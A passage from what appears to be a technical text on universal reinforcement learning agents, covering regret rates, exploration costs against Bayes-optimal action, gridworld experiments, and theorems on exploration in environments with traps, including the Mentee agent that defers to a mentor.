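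The lemma's proof adds up discounted averages that start at different steps, weighted so that every $d_k$ from $t_0$ to $m$ counts exactly once. Under geometric discounting with $\gamma = 0.9$, the average that starts at $t_0$ has weight 10 and each later one has weight 1. The weights add up to roughly $m$ and each average is below $\varepsilon$, so the total is at most about $\varepsilon m$. The averages also include differences after step $m$, and the term with $H_m(\varepsilon)$ pays for those. In general, the average that starts at $t$ has weight

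$$b_t = \Gamma_t\Big(\frac{1}{\gamma_t} - \frac{1}{\gamma_{t-1}}\Big) \quad \text{for } t > t_0.$$

If the discount function increased somewhere, $b_t$ would be negative there, and an upper bound on the average would no longer help.

### Which agents the theorem covers

Thompson sampling is the theorem's main application. The stated result is that its regret is sublinear in every recoverable environment of its class, but this relies on the proof of optimality in mean. That proof has a weak point concerning steps late in a block, which count as much toward regret as any other steps.

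Inq is strongly optimal and hence optimal in mean, so the theorem applies to it too. But Inq's guarantee needs a bounded horizon, and a process like the two rooms is recoverable only if the horizon grows, so the two results don't give a regret bound for Inq in such a process.

Optimality in mean is sufficient but not necessary for sublinear regret. Leike and colleagues show this with an agent that pulls a bandit's worse arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The agent is not optimal in mean, but its regret grows only logarithmically.

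The countable-class version of BayesExp also has sublinear regret in recoverable environments under geometric discounting, because it is weakly optimal. With this discounting, all the lemma's weights after the first equal 1, so the proof needs only the time-average of the expected gap to go to zero.

### If the discount function misbehaves

A bandit whose arms always give 0 and 1 shows why the weights have to be positive. If every even step has weight zero, an agent can pull the worse arm at all even steps without lowering its value, so its gap is zero but its regret is $m/2$. Oscillating weights cause the same problem even if they are all positive. If the weight is $\gamma^t$ at odd steps and $\gamma^t/t$ at even ones, pulling the worse arm at every even step loses a fraction of the value that shrinks to zero, but the regret is still $m/2$.

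Leike and colleagues exclude linearly growing horizons because, under those horizons, long experiments keep Thompson sampling from being weakly optimal. But they define regret as an expectation, and if the agent is optimal in mean, the probability that it is losing reward in the middle of such an experiment goes to zero.

A small change to the proof covers linearly growing horizons. The problematic term comes from rewards after step $m$, where $\pi_m$ might do much worse than the agent. We can let $\pi_m$ follow the optimal policy from step $m+1$ on, since this leaves its first $m$ rewards unchanged. By recoverability, its expected value at that point is at most slightly below the agent's, so the term becomes a vanishing fraction of $m$. This argument also fails if the horizon grows faster than linearly.

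### Why there is no rate

The theorem gives no rate at which the average regret falls, because $t_0$ depends on the environment in an unknown way. No single rate could hold for all recoverable computable environments. For any $m$, there are environments with two actions where a fixed list of $m$ bits determines which action gives a reward of 1 at each of the first $m$ steps. After that, both actions always give 1. Past actions never affect later rewards, so all these environments are recoverable. If the list is random, any agent picks the wrong action half the time on average, so for at least one list the agent's regret after $m$ steps is at least $m/2$. The environment where this happens is different for each $m$.

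### Rates in finite decision processes

Regret rates are known for classes of environments that limit how much the agent has to learn and how long the effects of a mistake can last. Suppose an agent acts for $T$ steps in a Markov decision process with $S$ states and $A$ actions. If the process is communicating, it has a finite diameter $D$, which is the largest expected number of steps between any two states when the agent uses the fastest policy for that pair. The agent therefore loses at most about $D$ steps to a mistake.

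UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm, has regret of order $DS\sqrt{AT}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. With $D = 20$, $S = 10$ and $A = 2$, this is about 28% of $T$ after a million steps and 2.8% after a hundred million. In the worst case, no algorithm can have regret of lower order than $\sqrt{DSAT}$. A related algorithm, REGAL, replaces $D$ with the largest difference in long-run reward between two starting states, which is smaller, but in 2013 nobody had a practical way to run it.

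Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, proved a similar bound for posterior sampling when the process restarts every $\tau$ steps. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a process from its posterior and follows the optimal policy for it until the next restart. Its expected regret is of order $\tau S\sqrt{AT}$. Restarts make every mistake repairable because the agent leaves even a trap state when the episode ends.

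The proof for Thompson sampling uses the fact that, given the history so far, the true process and the sampled one have the same probability distribution, so their optimal values are equal on average. The expected regret of an episode is therefore the expected difference between the value of the agent's policy in the sampled process and its value in the true one. Both values are for the policy the agent follows, so whenever the difference is large, the agent gets data that reduces it.

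The argument bounds Bayesian regret, which is regret averaged over the prior. An agent can have low Bayesian regret and still do badly in a process that is improbable under its prior. Osband and colleagues show that the bound carries over to any single process with positive prior probability, but it can become much looser. Because regret is never negative, a process with a prior probability of 1/1,000 can have up to 1,000 times the average regret. According to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), later algorithms that add optimism to posterior sampling also achieve tight worst-case bounds.

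Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that unmodified posterior sampling is nearly optimal. For $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, its Bayesian regret under any prior is of order $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$, plus a term that grows only logarithmically with $K$. Apart from logarithms, no algorithm can do better for every prior once $K$ is large. In terms of $T = HK$, the main term is $H\sqrt{SAT}$, which is smaller than the 2013 bound by a factor of $\sqrt{S}$, or ten for a process with 100 states. The earlier proof had the extra factor because it allowed for errors in the sampled transition probabilities in every direction at once. Goo and Hong compare both the sampled and the true probabilities with the observed transition frequencies, which confines the extra dependence on $S$ to a term that matters little when $K$ is large.

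### Posterior sampling without restarts

A universal agent gets no restarts, so it must decide when to draw a new environment from its posterior. Osband and Van Roy explain that drawing at fixed intervals does not work in general, because each change of policy may lose some reward and these losses add up to linear regret. UCRL2 changes its policy only when the number of times it has taken some action in some state has doubled, so the number of changes grows only logarithmically.

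Using the same rule for posterior sampling makes a regret bound harder to prove. The sampled environment and the true one have the same distribution when the agent draws the sample, but how long the agent keeps the sample may depend on both. Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and Csaba Szepesvári published a regret bound for such an agent in 2015, but Osband and Van Roy found an error in the proof.

The counterexample has one state and one action, whose reward is always 0 or always 1 with equal probability. The agent draws a new sample as soon as it gets a reward, or after 1,000 steps. If the true reward is 1 and the sample is 0, the agent corrects the mistake after one step, but if the true reward is 0 and the sample is 1, it keeps the false sample for 1,000 steps. The proof assumes that these errors cancel in expectation, but their expected sum differs from zero by almost 250.

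Xu, Dong and Van Roy (2022), in *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments*, avoid the problem by choosing at random when to resample. At each step, their agent draws a new process with probability $1-\gamma$, whatever has happened so far, and otherwise keeps the old one. It plans with $\gamma$ as its discount factor. If $\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{SA/T}$, its Bayesian regret in weakly communicating processes is of order $\tau S\sqrt{AT}$, where $\tau$ bounds the difference between the optimal policy's total reward and its long-run average reward times the number of steps. In the two-room environment, $\tau$ is 10, the reward lost on the way from B to A. Yi Ouyang and colleagues proved a bound of the same order in 2017, using a more complicated resampling rule that counts visits.

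For $S = 10$ and $A = 2$, the agent keeps a sample for about 220 steps on average if $T$ is a million, and about 2,200 if $T$ is a hundred million. Xu and colleagues point out that if $\gamma$ is fixed, the average regret does not go to zero. Recoverability leads to the same conclusion for processes like the two rooms, where the agent must look further ahead over time.

More recent work still relies on assumptions about the environment. *No-Regret Thompson Sampling for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2025) states that regret bounds without restarts generally require structure such as a finite diameter or weak communication. *The Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies posterior sampling without restarts to several candidate models with continuous states and uses stability conditions from control theory.

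### Countable sets of state representations

Nguyen, Maillard and colleagues (2013), in *Competing with an Infinite Set of Models in Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to the universal setting. Their agent does not know what the states are, but it has an infinite list of functions that each map every history to one of finitely many states. At least one function must turn the environment into a weakly communicating Markov decision process. The agent runs UCRL2 on more and more of these functions, then uses whichever seems to earn the most until its reward falls short of what the agent expected.

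With high probability, its regret compared with the optimal policy for a correct function is of order $DS\sqrt{A}\,T^{2/3}$, again ignoring logarithmic factors. If this function is number $j$ on the list, the time before the agent first considers it adds a term of up to $2^{\sqrt{j}}$, which is about 1,000 steps for number 100 and $10^{30}$ for number 10,000. The constants are also large. With $D = 20$, $S = 10$, $A = 2$ and a failure probability of 0.05, the main term of the explicit bound falls below $T$ only after about $10^{20}$ steps.

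*Optimal Regret Bounds for Selecting the State Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Maillard, Nguyen and colleagues, 2013) improved the regret bound for choosing among several representations to order $\sqrt{T}$, which is the best possible order even when the agent knows the states. None of these bounds covers the prime-or-composite environment, because no function from histories to finitely many states makes it Markov. The sublinear-regret theorem covers this environment but gives no rate.

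### Counting hypotheses instead of states

All these rates get worse as the number of states increases, even if the agent has little to learn. For posterior sampling without restarts, there is also a bound that depends on the complexity of the class of hypotheses. It applies to processes with finitely many states that the agent can observe, and it is a bound on Bayesian regret measured in normalised discounted value. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, this regret is at most of order

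$$\tau\, D_{\text{loc}} \sqrt{D_{\text{RVO}}\,(D_{\text{MB}} + 1)}\, \sqrt{(1-\gamma)\log\tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the most total reward the agent can lose by starting in a worse state. $D_{\text{RVO}}$ is roughly the number of separate experiments the agent may need before it can predict the results of the rest, and is at most the number of state–action pairs. $D_{\text{MB}}$ measures how quickly the number of distinguishable hypotheses grows as the agent's measurements become finer, and is zero for a finite class. $D_{\text{loc}}$ is the number of independent directions in which the hypotheses' predictions can vary after a single action.

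If the class contains only two hypotheses, $D_{\text{RVO}}$ is at most 1 and $D_{\text{loc}}$ at most 2, so for a given $\tau$ the bound does not depend on the number of states. However, the bound requires that the class contain no traps. Under every hypothesis, the optimal policy must have the same long-run average reward from every state, so that no action can reduce the best achievable average.

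## What exploration costs compared with Bayes-optimal action

Regret compares an agent with a policy that already knows the environment, which no learner can match. The Bayes-optimal agent is a closer standard, because it starts with the same prior and knows nothing more. The cost of exploring in any other way is the shortfall in value under that prior before the first step,

$$V^*_\xi - V^\pi_\xi \ge 0.$$

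Values in this section lie between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise.

### One safe arm and a hundred risky ones

Leike and colleagues use a family of bandits to show how large the shortfall can be. Each bandit has $n+1$ arms, and arm 1 always gives $1-\varepsilon$. In bandit $i$, arm $i+1$ always gives 1 and the remaining arms give 0. The agent knows everything except $i$. Let $n = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and let each bandit have a prior weight of 1/100.

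The Bayes-optimal agent pulls arm 1 forever, which is worth 0.99. A risky arm gives a reward with probability 1/100. Even if the agent could receive a reward of 1 at every step after a failed try, pulling a risky arm would be worth at most $0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.9 = 0.901$. Arm 1 behaves the same way in every bandit, so the agent learns nothing from pulling it and the comparison never changes. The agent loses 0.01 per step, or 1 over the first 100 steps.

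A Thompson-sampling agent never pulls arm 1, because it isn't the best arm in any of the bandits. It draws a bandit and pulls that bandit's best arm, which gives 0 in 99 cases out of 100. If the agent draws again at every step, it makes 49.5 wrong pulls on average, all within the first 100 steps, and then earns 1 per step forever. Its value under the prior is

$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_{k=0}^{99} 0.9^k \approx 0.10,$$

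compared with 0.99 for the Bayes-optimal agent.

### Keeping a wrong guess

The published algorithm does much worse because it keeps each sample for an effective horizon, which is 44 steps for an accuracy of 0.01. The first pull of a wrong arm refutes the sampled bandit, but the agent pulls the same arm 43 more times. On average it loses $49.5 \times 44 = 2{,}178$ before it reaches the best arm. In the first 100 steps it makes only three guesses and loses about 98. Its value under the prior is 0.0101.

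With the schedule $\varepsilon_t = 1/(t+1)$, the blocks can grow from 7 steps to more than 80, and the average loss rises to about 3,300.

Leike and colleagues give $n/2$ as the regret over $n$ steps and $1/(n - \gamma_{n-1})$ as the value under the prior, but these describe different agents. The regret is right for an agent that draws at every step, while the value formula gives about 0.01 here, close to the value with 44-step blocks.

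If the agent sampled a new environment as soon as an observation ruled out the old one, it would avoid the extra loss of reward in this bandit. It could also still finish a long path whose reward comes only at the end, since nothing along the way would rule out the sampled environment. However, Leike and colleagues' theorem does not cover this variant, and in stochastic environments a single observation often does not rule out any environment.

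### What optimism and BayesExp lose

An optimistic agent finds all 100 bandits equally promising, because each offers a reward of 1 per step. It picks one, deletes it after the first 0 and tries another, so under this prior it loses 49.5 on average, the same as Thompson sampling with a new draw at every step. But the optimistic agent ignores the prior weights. If bandit 100 has a weight of 0.95 and is the true one, the Bayes-optimal agent pulls the right arm immediately, and a Thompson-sampling agent does so with probability 0.95. An optimistic agent that breaks ties in numerical order tries the 99 other arms first.

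BayesExp's loss depends on the version. With the uniform prior, the agent starts with $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits to learn. The countable-class version explores in phases, and in a 44-step phase its information-seeking policy can test 44 different arms, for an expected gain of 3.4 bits. Once the agent has found the best arm, it has nothing left to learn, so this policy ranks all arms equally until the phase ends. If the agent chooses among them at random, it loses about 72 on average.

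| Agent | Average loss until it settles on the best arm | Value under the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | Never settles on it; loses 0.01 per step | 0.99 |
| Thompson sampling, new draw at every step | 49.5 | 0.10 |
| Thompson sampling, 44-step blocks | 2,178 | 0.010 |
| Optimism | 49.5 | 0.10 |
| BayesExp, countable-class version, 44-step phases | 72 | 0.016 |

Leike and colleagues describe Thompson sampling's exploration as more reward-oriented than BayesExp's, but that is no advantage here, because the agent can learn only from the risky arms and BayesExp changes arms after each failure. BayesExp's total loss is thirty times smaller than that of Thompson sampling with 44-step blocks, but its value is hardly higher. With $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards after the first 44 steps carry less than 1% of the weight, so finding the best arm at step 70 rather than step 2,000 adds little value.

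The finite-class version of BayesExp loses far more, because it keeps a refuted environment until its counter reaches the limit. With $\delta = 0.05$ and an accuracy of 0.1 in unnormalised value, it spends 13 phases of about 67 steps on each wrong arm, and first tries the right one after about 43,000 steps on average. The Bayes-optimal agent, which pulls arm 1 forever, makes no bad steps at this accuracy, because its loss of 0.01 per step is exactly 0.1 in unnormalised value.

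### When exploration pays for itself

Without discounting, exploration eventually earns more total reward, because the Bayes-optimal agent keeps losing 0.01 per step. Thompson sampling's total loss falls below the Bayes-optimal agent's after about 4,950 steps if it resamples at every step, and after about 218,000 steps if it resamples every 44 steps.

An agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ gives almost no weight to rewards that far in the future. A more patient Bayes-optimal agent would also search for the best arm. Searching until it finds the arm delays the full reward by 49.5 steps on average, which lowers its value by about $49.5(1-\gamma)$, while staying with arm 1 lowers it by 0.01. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore searches if $\gamma$ is above about 0.9998. Leike and colleagues see a general tension between asymptotic optimality, which concerns the distant future, and discounting, which gives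 priority to the present.

### A prior under which Thompson sampling loses almost nothing

Thompson sampling can also come arbitrarily close to Bayes-optimal value. Leike and colleagues point out that some classes, including the one Hutter used for AIXI, contain their own mixture $\xi$. If the agent draws $\xi$, it follows the Bayes-optimal policy for that block.

Suppose $\xi$ gets a prior weight of 0.999, and the environments it averages share the remaining 0.001 in their old proportions. The new mixture is then $0.999\,\xi + 0.001\,\xi = \xi$. Since $\xi$ and the mixture make the same predictions, the posterior weight of $\xi$ stays at 0.999. At each draw, the agent therefore picks $\xi$ with probability 0.999 and follows the Bayes-optimal policy. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and 44-step blocks, its value under the prior is at most about 0.001 below the Bayes-optimal value.

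For a universal prior, the value under the mixture is also the basis of Legg–Hutter intelligence, a measure Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. Leike and colleagues note that Thompson sampling can therefore score close to the maximum on this measure.

Adding the average of the 100 bandits to the class with a prior weight of 0.999 makes the agent learn much more slowly. It pulls arm 1 in almost every block and tries a risky arm once in 1,000 draws. Finding the best arm takes about 2.2 million steps on average instead of 2,178. The agent loses about 24,400 in undiscounted reward along the way, eleven times as much as under the original prior. The theorem on optimality in mean still applies, because every bandit keeps a positive prior weight.

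### The shortfall after learning

An agent that explores enough eventually comes close to Bayes-optimal action as well. Kim and Lee prove that if an agent's gap to the optimal value is eventually at most $\varepsilon$ in every environment of the class, its shortfall under the mixture, measured from the current history, is eventually at most $\varepsilon$ too. The proof starts from

$$V^*_\xi(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\xi(h_{<t}) \;\le\; \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\,\big(V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\big).$$

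The right side is the agent's average gap under its posterior. As in the proof for Thompson sampling, a finite set of environments eventually has almost all the posterior weight, and the agent's gap is at most about $\varepsilon$ in each of them. Inq is strongly optimal, so its shortfall goes to zero.

The inequality is easy to check in the bandit. Once a Thompson-sampling agent has found the best arm, only one bandit is left in its posterior, and it acts as a Bayes-optimal agent would from then on. The result compares only what the two agents can still earn, so it excludes the reward the Thompson-sampling agent lost during the search.

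### Gridworld experiments

The bandit is simple enough to solve exactly. For larger environments, researchers have compared approximations of these agents in small simulated worlds. Aslanides and colleagues used a $10 \times 10$ maze in which one tile is a dispenser. At each step the agent moves to a neighbouring tile or stays where it is, and observes only which of the four adjacent tiles are walls. It gets $-1$ for walking over an empty tile and $-10$ for bumping into a wall. On the dispenser, it gets 100 with probability 0.75. The dispenser looks like an empty tile, so the agent can recognise it only by the reward.

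They could not give the agents a class of all possible mazes. Even a $6 \times 6$ grid with two kinds of tile has $2^{36}$ versions, or about 70 billion. They used two smaller models instead:

- In the location model, the agent knows the maze and the dispenser's reward probability but not the dispenser's position, which gives 100 hypotheses.
- In the Dirichlet model, the agent has separate beliefs about every tile, so it is also uncertain about the walls, the number of dispensers and how often they pay.

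All agents started with a uniform prior and used a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$. To choose an action, they simulated 600 possible futures, looking six steps ahead. The results are averages over 50 runs. Aslanides's thesis, which used the same software, typically used runs of 200 steps.

Thompson sampling earned clearly less reward than the approximate Bayes-optimal agent, and its results varied widely between runs. In Aslanides's 50 runs, it never found the dispenser before step 50. As in the bandit, one reason is that the agent picks a tile, walks there and waits, even though four steps without reward are already strong evidence against the tile. A real dispenser would fail four times in a row only 0.4% of the time. The Bayes-optimal agent keeps moving, because each tile it rules out makes the unvisited ones more likely to hold the dispenser.

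The other reason is that the planner looks only six steps ahead, so if the sampled dispenser is farther away, the agent sees no reward and does nothing useful. Aslanides found no good compromise on the planning range, because a longer one lets the agent reach distant tiles but also makes it wait longer on wrong ones.

Thompson sampling did relatively better when computing time was limited, because it plans with one environment at a time instead of all 100, so each simulated future takes much less computation. The difference in reward shrank when Aslanides and colleagues gave both agents 100 milliseconds per action and had them plan ten steps ahead. Thompson sampling also beat Q-learning, a standard method that learns the values of actions directly and here took random actions 5% of the time. Q-learning's average reward was still negative after 200 steps, but the comparison is somewhat unfair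 to it because it treated different places with the same surrounding walls as one state.

Other runs show how an agent can lose reward by exploring too much or too little. The information-seeking policy that BayesExp follows while exploring visited 98.8% of the reachable tiles in 200 steps with the Dirichlet model. In one run, the agent reached the dispenser at step 72 but kept walking because this policy ignores reward. At the other extreme, Aslanides gave a Bayes-optimal agent a prior under which the neighbouring tiles were probably traps. The maze had no traps, but the agent stayed in its corner for the whole run.

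### The limits of planning six steps ahead

Looking only six steps ahead is a severe restriction for an agent with $\gamma = 0.99$. Those steps carry 6% of the discount weight, and the effective horizon for an accuracy of 0.01 is 459 steps. The published Thompson-sampling algorithm would keep its first sample for longer than a 200-step run. The simulated agent therefore gives up wrong guesses much sooner than the published one, but it often can't plan a route to the tile it needs to test. We can't infer from its poor results how much the exact algorithm would lose.

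Aslanides also tested an agent that knew the true maze. It still earned less than the theoretical optimum because the planner wasted many simulations on loops, such as moving left and then right again. This loss came from planning alone, since the agent had nothing to learn.

With the location model, two agents that ignore reward and seek improbable percepts earned more than the approximate Bayes-optimal agent. Once they had found the dispenser, it was the only remaining source of randomness, so they stayed there. Aslanides had expected that no agent with the same model and prior would earn more than the Bayes-optimal agent. Raising the number of simulated futures to 2,000 changed little, and he left the result unexplained.

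Bayes-optimality guarantees the highest reward averaged over all possible dispenser positions, assuming exact planning. The experiment used one position and approximate planning, so its result does not contradict the definition. Another agent can do better in a particular maze if its behavior happens to suit that maze. Aslanides and colleagues observed this with an agent that acts on the simplest hypothesis not yet refuted, where "simple" meant early in a fixed list of tiles. It beat the Bayes-optimal agent when the dispenser always gave a reward and was near the start. When the dispenser gave a reward only 75% of the time, the agent waited on the first tile for the entire run, because no number of failures could strictly refute its hypothesis.

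Even the model's effect on reward is unclear. Aslanides's thesis reports that the Bayes-optimal agent earned considerably less with the Dirichlet model than with the location model, but the 2017 paper reports that it earned significantly more. Both report that the agent explored more with the Dirichlet model.

To measure the shortfall under the prior, an experiment would have to draw a new dispenser position for each run and average the results. Testing long-run optimality would take much longer runs. In the bandit, exploration takes thousands of steps to make up for the reward it gives up, so the Bayes-optimal agent would look best by a wide margin in a 200-step run.

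### Inq on larger grids

Cohen and colleagues used the same software to compare Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling on $10 \times 10$ and $20 \times 20$ grids, each with one dispenser that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. They again averaged over 50 runs, with $\gamma = 0.99$, 600 simulated futures and a planning horizon of six steps. They set Inq's exploration constant $\eta$ to 1 after finding that values up to 1 worked well.

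On the small grid, all three agents performed about equally well. On the large one, Inq and BayesExp were about equal, and both did better than Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues think this is because the sampled dispenser is more often out of planning range on a large grid, where the Thompson-sampling agent then moves at random. Inq and BayesExp always have a reason to visit the nearest unexplored tiles.

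The result supports using information gain to guide exploration when agents plan only a few steps ahead. It is weaker evidence about strong optimality, Inq's special advantage. The planning range limited Inq's expeditions to six steps, but the proof needs expeditions of every length. A grid also suits both information-seeking agents, because exploring it well mostly means visiting new tiles.

### AIQI against an approximation of AIXI

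Kim and Lee compared AIQI with MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation of AIXI that plans by simulating possible futures, on three small tasks. One was rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. The others were Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck, and finding a goal on a $4 \times 4$ grid. Both agents learned with context tree weighting, an efficient way to average over many models that predict the next bit from a limited number of earlier bits.

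The agents looked 4 steps ahead in rock-paper-scissors, 2 in poker and 12 on the grid. MC-AIXI-CTW simulated 200 futures per action in the first two tasks and 40 on the grid. It ran for 10,000 steps and AIQI for 100,000, with eight runs per experiment. Given the same computing time, AIQI did better in all three tasks, mainly because it doesn't plan and so chooses each action much faster.

Kim and Lee reduced MC-AIXI-CTW's running time and, on the grid, its number of simulations to keep the experiments manageable. They note that it can reach optimal play with orders of magnitude more computation. Their AIQI departed from the theory. It used only as many predictors as there were steps in its horizon, without the extra ones the proof requires, and its share of random actions started near 100% and gradually fell to a minimum of 1%.

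MC-AIXI-CTW also explored at random. With its rock-paper-scissors settings, it still chose about 95% of its actions at random after 5,000 steps, halfway through its run. A Bayes-optimal agent would not do this, so the experiment compares how efficiently AIQI and MC-AIXI-CTW use computing time and does not measure how much reward AIQI loses by exploring.

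## Exploration where some mistakes are permanent

In a bandit, or in a maze without traps, an agent loses only a limited amount of reward from each experiment. If the environment contains a trap, the agent can lose all its future reward in one experiment. Asymptotic optimality does not penalize this, because an agent in a trap is already doing as well as it can from there. Cohen and colleagues proved that, under a mild assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent eventually either causes its own destruction or loses the ability to do so.

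### An untested lever

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1/2 at every step until it pulls a lever. After that, every reward is 0 in environment $\mu$ and 1 in environment $\nu$. The agent considers only these two environments and gives $\nu$ a prior weight of 1/1,000. The true environment is $\mu$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

An agent that is asymptotically optimal in both environments, by any of the four definitions, must pull the lever in $\nu$ with probability one. Otherwise, it would have a positive chance of never pulling the lever and staying about 1/2 below the optimal value forever. The two environments look the same until the first pull, so the agent pulls the lever in $\mu$ too. After that it earns nothing, but its gap to the optimal value is zero because no policy can earn more from there.

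The agents differ only in how long they wait:

- An optimistic agent pulls the lever at the first step.
- Inq, with its exploration constant $\eta = 1$, pulls it within 88 steps on average.
- BayesExp, with $\varepsilon_t = 1/\sqrt{t}$, starts an exploration phase at about step 7,700, when its threshold falls below the 0.0114 bits it expects to learn.
- Thompson sampling with 44-step blocks draws $\nu$ once in 1,000 draws, so it lasts about 44,000 steps on average.

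The Bayes-optimal agent never pulls the lever, because a pull is worth 0.001 and staying is worth 0.5.

### The "try everything" lemma

The class of all computable environments contains an environment like $\nu$ for every plan an agent might try. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove their "try everything" lemma. If a program can recognise a kind of situation and that kind of situation recurs infinitely often, then for any computable deterministic policy and any number of steps $m$, a strongly optimal agent will, with probability one, follow that policy for $m$ steps from such a situation infinitely often. The lemma relies on their No Heaven assumption, which is that no policy in the true environment has a value approaching 1, the maximum.

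For the proof, suppose first that the plan is a single action, which the agent takes exactly $n-1$ times in these situations and then never again. Some computable environment behaves like the true one until the agent takes the action for the $n$-th time, and gives a reward of 1 forever afterwards. The agent's history fits both environments. Whenever the situation recurs, the optimal value in the second environment is 1, but the agent's value there stays below 1 by a fixed margin unless it has a substantial chance of taking the action. A strongly optimal agent must therefore keep a substantial chance of doing so, and with probability one it eventually takes the action an $n$-th time.

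The argument for single actions extends to longer plans by induction. If the agent completes the first $m-1$ steps of an $m$-step plan infinitely often, then each time, one more step might lead to maximal reward forever, so the single-action argument applies to that last step.

### Destruction or incapacity

The theorem applies the lemma to an arbitrary event $E$. The event is accessible infinitely often if, for some $k$ and some $\varepsilon > 0$, following a particular computable policy for $k$ steps from a recognisable situation that keeps recurring causes $E$ with probability at least $\varepsilon$. Under the No Heaven assumption, a strongly optimal agent tries this infinitely often. The chance that $E$ has not happened after $n$ separate tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound is about 0.00004 after 1,000 tries. So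 with probability one, $E$ either happens or becomes inaccessible.

If $E$ is the agent's destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, reasoning that an advanced agent in the real world could lose every opportunity to destroy itself only by losing most of its other abilities too. They leave "destruction" undefined because the theorem holds for every event, good or bad.

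The word "incapacitated" can be too strong, however, because an event also counts as inaccessible if its probability per try keeps shrinking. Suppose an agent improves its precautions so that its first try is fatal with probability 1/4, the next with 1/9, then 1/16, and so on. It survives infinitely many tries with probability 1/2, and it may lose no abilities.

The No Heaven assumption is easy to satisfy. It allows a reward of 1 infinitely often, as long as the agent can't get nearly maximal reward over most of its effective horizon. It also depends on the reward scale, so halving all rewards in the true environment makes the assumption true without changing the best policies. Cohen and colleagues add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even without the assumption. This is plausible for BayesExp and Inq, which seek information regardless of reward, but doubtful for Thompson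 sampling. If it samples an environment in which the current action earns 1 forever, it has no reason to do anything else.

### Weakly optimal agents and Thompson sampling

Cohen and colleagues state a second theorem for weakly optimal agents. It requires the dangerous situation to recur regularly, taking up a share of all steps that does not fall to zero. The proof works for single actions but is incomplete for longer plans. A weakly optimal agent may complete the first $m-1$ steps of a plan infinitely often but ever more rarely. Refusing the last step then has a vanishing effect on the time-average of the difference between the optimal value and the agent's value.

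The theorem fails for some agents. Suppose action 0 gives a reward of 0.95, action 1 gives 0, and taking action 1 twice in a row at any time destroys the agent. With $\gamma = 0.9$, even if taking action 1 twice led to a reward of 1 forever, it would be worth at most 0.9 beforehand, because the first step earns nothing. This is less than the 0.95 from always taking action 0. Consider an agent that takes action 1 once with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, always follows it with action 0, and switches to BayesExp if it ever sees anything unexpected. Taking action 1 once at a time is enough to find any improvement that is available on more than a vanishing share of steps. The agent is therefore weakly optimal in all computable environments, and it is never destroyed in this one.

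The theorem still holds for plans short enough that the possible gain outweighs the delay. If an $m$-step plan might lead to maximal reward, it is worth at least $\gamma^{m-1}$ in the environment where it does. A weakly optimal agent must therefore keep trying the plan if the agent's value stays below $\gamma^{m-1}$. For example, an agent with a value of 1/2 and $\gamma = 0.9$ must keep trying all such plans of up to seven steps.

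Thompson sampling has been proven optimal only in mean, and neither theorem, as stated, covers optimality in mean. The argument for short plans still carries over to it if the probability of being in the dangerous situation does not fade over time. The lever example meets this condition, and we can also see directly that Thompson sampling ends up in the trap there.

### Stopping, or ruling out disasters first

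One response is to keep the Bayes-optimal agent and accept that it may stop exploring. A researcher who helped prove the theorem recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, though he might have been missing something wonderful. Similarly, the Bayes-optimal agent never pulls the lever, so it earns 1/2 forever even if $\nu$ is the true environment. Its caution depends entirely on its prior. If $\nu$ had a weight of 0.6, the agent would pull the lever immediately.

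Sunehag and Hutter suggest another approach, in which the agent first rules out every action that would lead to disaster in some environment of its class, and then chooses optimistically among the rest. The error bounds for optimistic agents then apply to the environments with those actions removed. The agent never pulls the lever, whatever weight $\nu$ has. However, the best action may be among those it rules out. In Hutter's heaven-and-hell example, it would have to rule out both actions, which would leave it with no choice, so it has to consider both. The same happens at every step in the class of all computable environments, since every action leads to permanent punishment in some environment. The method therefore needs a class that already excludes most disasters.

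### Mentee: leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues' own proposal is an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. It either takes the Bayes-optimal action or lets a mentor, such as a human, choose. It has a prior over environments and another over the policies the mentor might be following. Both need finite entropy and must include the truth. Mentee defers to the mentor with probability

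$$\beta(h_{<t}) = \sum_{m \ge 1}\; \sum_{k=0}^{\min\{m-1,\,t\}} \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)} \min\Big\{1,\; \frac{\eta}{m}\, V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}(h_{<t})\Big\}.$$

Here $V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}$ is how much Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to learn from watching the mentor act for $m$ steps. The rule is almost the same as Inq's, but Inq follows the most informative policy it can find, while Mentee can learn only from what the mentor chooses to do.

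If the effective horizon is bounded, then with probability one, Mentee's probability of deferring goes to zero and its value is, in the long run, at least as high as the mentor's. The first result holds because the finite entropy of the priors limits how much Mentee can learn in total, as in the proof for Inq. Once Mentee has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can predict what the mentor's policy would earn, and by the merging theorem it can also predict what its own policy earns. If the mentor's policy were better by a fixed amount, Mentee would detect this and change its behaviour. Because Mentee maximises expected reward, it may also do better than the mentor, which an agent that only imitates could not.

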